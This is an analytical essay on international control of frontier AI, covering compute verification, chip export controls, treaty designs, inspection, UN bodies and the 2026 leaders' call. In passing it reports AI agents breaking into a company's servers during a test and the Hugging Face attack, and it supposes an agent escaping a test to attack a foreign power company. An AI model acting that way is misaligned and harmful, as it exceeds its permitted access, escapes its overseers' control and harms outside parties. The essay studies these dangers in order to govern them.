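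A stolen model is also far easier to move than a stolen bomb. Inspectors who discovered an illegal model a week after training might find that copies had already left the country. The nuclear non-proliferation system has survived some failures, including North Korea's bomb. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many, so their plan would need a better record than any arms treaty has achieved.

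Chemical inspection also resembles AI inspection because ordinary companies make and use many of the chemicals that can go into weapons, so inspectors have to distinguish between legal and illegal uses of the same material. But a right to inspect is of little use if governments think using it is too hostile, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to accuse each other. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, yet international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection of another.

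### Export controls check the buyer

Governments already control AI chips, but not to verify compliance with limits on AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and has since extended the controls to other countries. Officials decide who may buy a chip and where it may go. They don't check whether the buyer trains a dangerous model, and the controls don't limit what an American company may train at home. The controls can slow a rival, but neither side can use them to verify that the other is keeping to a shared limit.

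The controls are also negotiable. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. China would be unlikely to see such a system as neutral supervision.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that fall under export controls. One method is to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer.

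Location checks would help keep a treaty's register accurate, but they don't reveal what a chip is computing. They can also create distrust when only one side controls them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such functions. A shared system would need a design that engineers from both sides could examine.

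Verification might eventually make some export bans unnecessary. Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could check how foreign customers use their chips, American companies could sell more chips abroad and the government could still prevent military use. This would give Nvidia a commercial reason to support inspections, and China a reason to accept them.

### When fewer chips are enough

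Chip counting works only while dangerous models need a lot of chips. Miotti warns that efficiency gains could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

The draft's research restrictions would probably slow these gains considerably, since most researchers want a legal job and colleagues to talk to. The restrictions would work less well against a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to detect.

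Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim. They doubt that anyone can permanently stop an ability from spreading, and would use verification to monitor the most advanced models while others prepare defences. If a new model was unusually good at hacking, for example, software companies could fix the flaws it found before weaker developers caught up. This plan makes sense for defending against hacking, but it doesn't help much against superintelligence if, as Scher and colleagues believe, no adequate defence exists. Efficiency gains are therefore a much bigger problem for a halt that lasts decades than for one that lasts a few years.

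### What inspectors might see

A foreign inspector in a data centre could learn how a company trains its models, or even steal the weights. Military data centres hold more dangerous secrets. The draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

A better protection is to automate the inspection on a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides guard. The developer would load its model, the inspectors would load their tests, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial used chips designed to keep the data secret during a test. Current chips may not be secure against a foreign intelligence service.

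The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites. No major power would sign without that concession, but it creates an obvious place to hide an illegal project. Better technology can improve both the owner's secrecy and the inspector's confidence, but until it is available, increasing one usually reduces the other.

Researchers could also lose some privacy. An authoritarian government could use a treaty to justify tracking scientists it already distrusts. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since between one and ten people might control it. That reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon, whereas the surveillance would begin at once. Limits such as restricting interviews to agreed questions would help. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews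 more reliable but be very easy to abuse.

### If a state refuses

MIRI's draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up its AI hardware or call for sanctions. Any member may then take what the draft calls *protective actions* against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

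Force is supposed to be a last resort. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons, limit the damage, stop once the danger had passed and leave without taking territory. A member could withdraw from the treaty after a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and it could still be attacked later.

Scher and colleagues point to attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, including the Stuxnet computer attack and the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. They argue that a clear threat makes an attack less likely to be needed. Such a threat may work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but it is much less believable against China or the United States, because nobody could bomb a data centre in either country without risking nuclear war. Scher and colleagues' consensus rule also means the council could never find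 either country guilty without that country's own vote.

The legal basis for such strikes is also uncertain. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but this promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the draft cites, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it permits a strike beforehand. A government that believed its AI was safe would regard the strike simply as an attack on its territory.

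False accusations would also be a serious danger. Suppose one of 1,000 suspicious buildings contains an illegal cluster, and a test wrongly flags 2% of the others. The test would flag about 20 buildings with no illegal cluster, as well as the one that has it. A government that bombed a flagged building would nearly always hit the wrong one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend responding gradually to unclear evidence. A country would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown.

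*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which examines earlier security agreements, leaves the question of how to respond to confirmed violations for future research. The strongest argument for including force among the responses is that sanctions alone did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. The United States is unlikely to join such an agreement for now, since Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, according to El Cronista.

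Scher and colleagues also mention a less violent option than missile strikes. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running, so a country that left the treaty would gradually lose the use of its chips. This would require secure hardware that engineers have not yet built. Governments would also have to accept that a rival could switch off their data centres during an unrelated dispute.

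## Treaties and international bodies

Every proposal for an international AI agency depends on which governments consent to it, because there is no world parliament to overrule those that refuse. Foreign inspectors, for example, can enter a data centre only if the host country's government has agreed to let them in. Campaigners and scientists have asked for bodies ranging from an office that collects accident reports to an agency that could forbid a training run. The more an agency could forbid, the harder it would be to set up.

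### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

PauseAI wants an agency like the IAEA to approve training runs and deployments. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison when he proposed an international AI institution in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). To do what PauseAI wants, the agency would need the power to make countries declare their chips and planned training runs, inspect the sites and refuse permission. It would also need somebody to punish violations.

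The IAEA has only some of these powers. It can't stop a country from building a reactor. It inspects under agreements with individual countries. If it finds a violation, its 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France can veto any response.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for the countries that lead AI development, which an AI agency would most need to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency with the same rules could require full inspections in Kenya but not in the United States or China. To be useful, it would need those two countries to accept more inspection than the nuclear powers have ever granted the IAEA.

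American consent would be hard to get. A treaty needs the votes of 67 of the 100 senators, so even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported one, it would still need eleven Republicans and a president willing to ratify it. A president can also make an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it almost as easily. In China, the Communist Party's leaders would decide, which could be much quicker but gives campaigners very little chance to influence them.

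### A body for standards and incidents

The containment body that 463 scientists requested in October 2026 would mainly write standards and collect incident reports, so it would need far less power than the system another group of scientists proposed two years earlier. That group wanted national authorities to respond to AI incidents, and eventually an international body to make sure that every state adopted "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires", as Fortune (2024) reported. A tripwire is a warning sign, agreed in advance, that obliges somebody to act.

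Civil aviation offers a better model than nuclear inspection for such a body. Two-thirds of the 36-member council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt a safety standard, which takes effect unless most member countries object. ICAO can't ground an airliner, but a country that doesn't follow the standard has to notify the others, and they may refuse to let its aircraft land. Airlines therefore have a strong commercial reason to comply.

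An AI standards body could start with a few countries, because each new member would add reports and expertise. But reporting would be compulsory only if the countries that host frontier developers, or at least those developers' biggest markets, required it by law. The European Union, for example, could require American or Chinese companies to report incidents as a condition of selling in Europe.

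### Who has to agree to a treaty

Campaigners disagree about who should negotiate a treaty. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign, while MIRI and the organisers of the Red Lines call would begin with smaller groups of countries. The UN General Assembly could approve a treaty's text by majority vote, but the treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

A treaty's conditions for entry into force can matter as much as its rules. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is still not in force. PauseAI therefore has a good reason to want a treaty that no single country can block, though one without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier developers.

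### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign it that September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

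A signature alone doesn't bind a country to the convention's rules. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it lacked them a year after the first signatures. Joe Biden's administration signed for the United States, but Donald Trump's is unlikely to ratify it.

The convention would bind governments rather than companies. A government that ratifies it must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle. It must also require risk assessments, give people a way to complain and set up a national body to oversee compliance. It must apply these duties in full to its own authorities and to companies that act on their behalf.

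The main compromise concerned other companies. Civil-society groups that observed the negotiations wanted companies to have the same duties as governments, while the United States and some others wanted much more freedom. Under the final text, each country must address the risks from private companies, but it may choose between applying the convention's duties to them and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The EU can cite its AI Act. A less strict government might claim that a voluntary promise such as the White House Accord was enough, and the convention has no court to rule on that claim. Governments would report to a conference of the parties, where other members could criticise them.

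The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to work that protects national security. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's servers during a test, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption wouldn't have covered the test, particularly if the agents had reached personal data.

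The convention's clause closest to the campaigners' demands obliges each country to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. A government can meet this obligation by considering a ban and deciding against it. The convention gives rights groups a useful legal argument in the countries that ratify it, but it doesn't create an inspectorate or limit how powerful a model may become.

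### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN began with a panel of 40 experts to provide evidence and a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly agreed by consensus to establish both in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and objected that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies (AP, 2026). Russia and China voted in favour, along with America's allies in Europe and Asia.

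The panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its main findings. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have roughly 10%.

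Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel. That may be wise for a body that needs the trust of both China and the EU, but it leaves governments to decide how to respond to the evidence. The panel can at least work quickly. Its September brief on the loss of human control described the Hugging Face attack, which had happened only about two months earlier.

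All 193 UN members met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, together with companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. Governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, whereas most other groups put safety first. A treaty on safety alone would therefore offer many governments little of what they most want. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised, some participants thought the Dialogue had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI rules, while others found it too abstract.

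The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, and its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. António Guterres, who proposed an international framework, leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it.

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, the EU and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made the safety commitments that several of them later weakened, and governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes.

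Safety was no longer the central topic at the next two summits. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused on development and access. None of the four summits produced a binding rule, but they helped create the institutes that now test frontier models. Campaigners could build on those institutes more easily than on another declaration.

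The G7 has not met the calls for global regulation of frontier AI. Its leaders invited AI executives to lunch at their summit in Évian in June 2026 and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for companies to report on how they manage AI risks.

### China's new organisation and the talks with Washington

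China is setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, which should appeal to the governments that asked in Geneva for skills and infrastructure. It could eventually set safety standards, but the officials' description doesn't include an inspectorate.

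The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which tries to secure supplies of chips and raw materials. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The United States also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of AI growth. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders also signed the call for control of frontier AI in September.

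On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

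An incident channel between the United States and China could be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could explain what had happened and help both sides shut the agent down. But the channel doesn't oblige either government to regulate its developers, and a third country whose hospital was attacked would not be part of it. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the deal as narrow, though the deal does include the two governments that any halt would need.

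### The world leaders' call of September 2026

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
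2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

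The first 22 endorsers came from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Nordic and Baltic countries: Støre of Norway, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo of Finland, Mette Frederiksen of Denmark, Kristrún Frostadóttir of Iceland, Kristen Michal of Estonia and Edgars Rinkēvičs of Latvia.
- The rest of Europe: Friedrich Merz of Germany, Micheál Martin of Ireland, Rob Jetten of the Netherlands, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Maia Sandu of Moldova and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.
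- The Middle East and Central Asia: Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (Hakan Fidan, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani and Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan).
- Africa, Asia-Pacific and North America: William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, Anthony Albanese of Australia and Mark Carney of Canada.

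Published country counts differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 20, which matches the list, while FLI gives 22, perhaps because it counted names. The call remained open, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission.

The first list included none of the Security Council's five permanent members, nor India, Japan, South Korea or any Latin American country. Hindustan Times singled out the absence of the United States, China, Britain and France. Britain and France don't seem to have stayed away because they oppose cooperation. France put frontier AI on the Security Council's agenda that same week. In November Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their international AI initiatives could support each other, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway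 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement has no legal force.

The table compares the leaders' requests with the closest demands from campaigners and scientists.

| Subject | The leaders' call | Closest civil-society demand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory before deployment, under protocols that companies develop | FLI: a licence before development and before release |
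| Outside evaluators | "sufficient access to assess risks" | Rights groups: independent certification against international standards |
| Common standards | Governments coordinate them | October's scientists: an international body standardises containment |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | October's scientists: a report on every security incident that involves a containment failure |
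| Countries without frontier developers | Access to expertise and evaluation | PauseAI: a veto over deployments for a large coalition of states |
| International institution | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | PauseAI: an agency that approves training runs |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | Existential Risk Observatory: a pause if government institutes find the risk unacceptable |
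| Dangerous research | No request | FLI: a halt to recursive self-improvement |
| Liability and penalties | No request | Rights groups: civil and criminal liability, including for executives |
| Deadline | None | Red Lines campaign: enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |

The leaders and the campaigners agree on independent evaluation, incident reports and a role for the UN. They differ most over what should happen when a test goes badly. Under the call, a model that crossed a dangerous threshold would trigger a meeting, but no one would have to stop training during the talks.

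A more basic weakness of the first request is that the leaders want testing to be "mandatory" but address the request to companies, which can't pass laws. The endorsers could make testing compulsory in their own countries without waiting for anyone. Testing before deployment also wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in began during a test.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's appeals and asked for much more. Its president, Aguirre, wanted every country to require companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar from its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the call itself by urging pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

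Market exclusion is the most practical item on Aguirre's list because a country can do it without a treaty. The safety guarantee he demands is much harder to provide, and a strict regulator might never issue a licence.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, objected to the focus on a new global agreement, arguing that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments can enforce existing law while negotiating a treaty, and doing so would produce evidence about which powers the treaty still needs to add. But European law gives regulators little power over unreleased American models, and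 hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors may struggle to prove when an AI agent chose the target.

Guterres endorsed the idea of an international institution in nearly the same words the leaders used, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He can encourage UN members to create one but can't create it himself.

### The Security Council session

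AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, called the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, so it belongs on the agenda of a body responsible for peace and security.

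Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who lead American frontier companies, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. This was more international coordination than the US government would accept. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

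China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian technology site CNews, he suggested that the opposing position helped "some major powers" try to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. China has an interest in this argument because it is in second place, and international limits on the leader would help it. It has also been building its own organisation in Shanghai, where it would presumably have more influence than in New York.

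The American worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable, because in an agency where each country had one vote, governments that censor and spy on their own citizens could help write the rules. But this is a reason to design the agency carefully rather than reject it, and MIRI's draft, for example, gives the United States a veto over every important decision. The Trump administration seems to object to more than authoritarian influence, since it also voted against a scientific panel that has no power over anyone.

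Two days after Kratsios spoke, the United States announced its dialogue with China. The administration will evidently discuss AI dangers with a rival if it controls its own side of the talks and no third party can overrule it. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by seeking a bilateral agreement on one danger than by asking for a world regulator.

The Security Council could in theory bind every country without a treaty, because UN members must carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered all of them to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on frontier AI would be the quickest way to set a universal rule, but the United States could veto it.

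### The Second Committee vote

In November, UN members split over a much milder resolution, which Russia introduced to support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and promote developing countries' access to the technology. The Second Committee, in which all UN members discuss economic and development questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57.

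EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42, the figure that circulated in Russian media. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution the committee considered that day, so it may have confused the two votes. The draft passed under either count, and the full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

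China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The opponents gave different reasons:

- The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections.
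- Britain complained that there was no consensus.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such reasons as tricks to delay important decisions. He said Western governments particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI. He had an obvious interest in portraying them as selfish, but the voting pattern fits a dispute over who should benefit from AI.

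The 79 governments that voted for the text were not voting for binding safety rules. Not all of the 57 that voted against it wanted to leave AI unregulated. Norway voted no two months after its prime minister had proposed an international institution, and Canada and Australia, whose leaders had endorsed his call, also voted no. Governments that want stricter control of frontier models can still oppose a text because of its sponsors, its wording or how it was negotiated.

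Zambia abstained for another reason, the lack of secure funding for developing countries to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. A treaty negotiation can last years and needs lawyers and engineers, so poor countries may have a vote but very little influence over the text. Paying for their experts would be a cheap way to make a universal process fairer.

### A small coalition or a universal treaty

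Under a universal treaty, developers couldn't avoid the rules by moving to another country, and countries that can't build frontier models would have a say in rules that affect them. But negotiators often have to weaken the text until every important country accepts it. A small group of countries can agree on stricter rules sooner, though it may leave out those whose behaviour matters most.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an example of a treaty that started with a small group and eventually included every UN member. About two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987. It needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided the members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members then stopped importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out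 expensive.

An AI treaty could adopt both features. If it required members to host two-thirds of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the United States would have to be a member, because all other countries together have about 25%. The 20 countries behind the September call have at most about 10%, the share outside the United States and China, so they can't halt frontier development through their own laws, however strict.

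These countries have leverage because developers want to sell to their customers. They could refuse to buy models from developers that don't report incidents or admit independent evaluators, as Aguirre proposes. A company might readily give up sales in Iceland, but it would be more reluctant to lose Germany, Canada and Australia together, and even more reluctant to lose the whole EU. Hospitals and businesses in the countries refusing to buy might also lose access to the best models, whereas importers of ozone-depleting chemicals could increasingly buy substitutes. Trump might retaliate too, since he threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

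Whether a agreement can start without every country depends on the kind of rule. An incident registry becomes more useful with each country that joins, and a flaw reported in Singapore can help a developer in Toronto even if China reports nothing, so a coalition should set one up without waiting for everyone. A worldwide halt needs every country to comply, because a single one that ignored it could endanger all the others. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 members and has saved many lives without the United States, Russia or China, but a ban on superintelligence would fail at its main purpose without the United States and China.

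The MAP-AI letter favours several overlapping initiatives, which fit this division of work better than PauseAI's single treaty. The September coalition could begin with shared evaluations and incident reports, while Washington and Beijing use their new dialogue to discuss limits on the most dangerous research. The coalition should publish its entry conditions and help poorer members meet them. Otherwise, countries left out of the drafting may see its standards as another attempt to keep the technology in a few hands, and may turn to the organisation in Shanghai instead.
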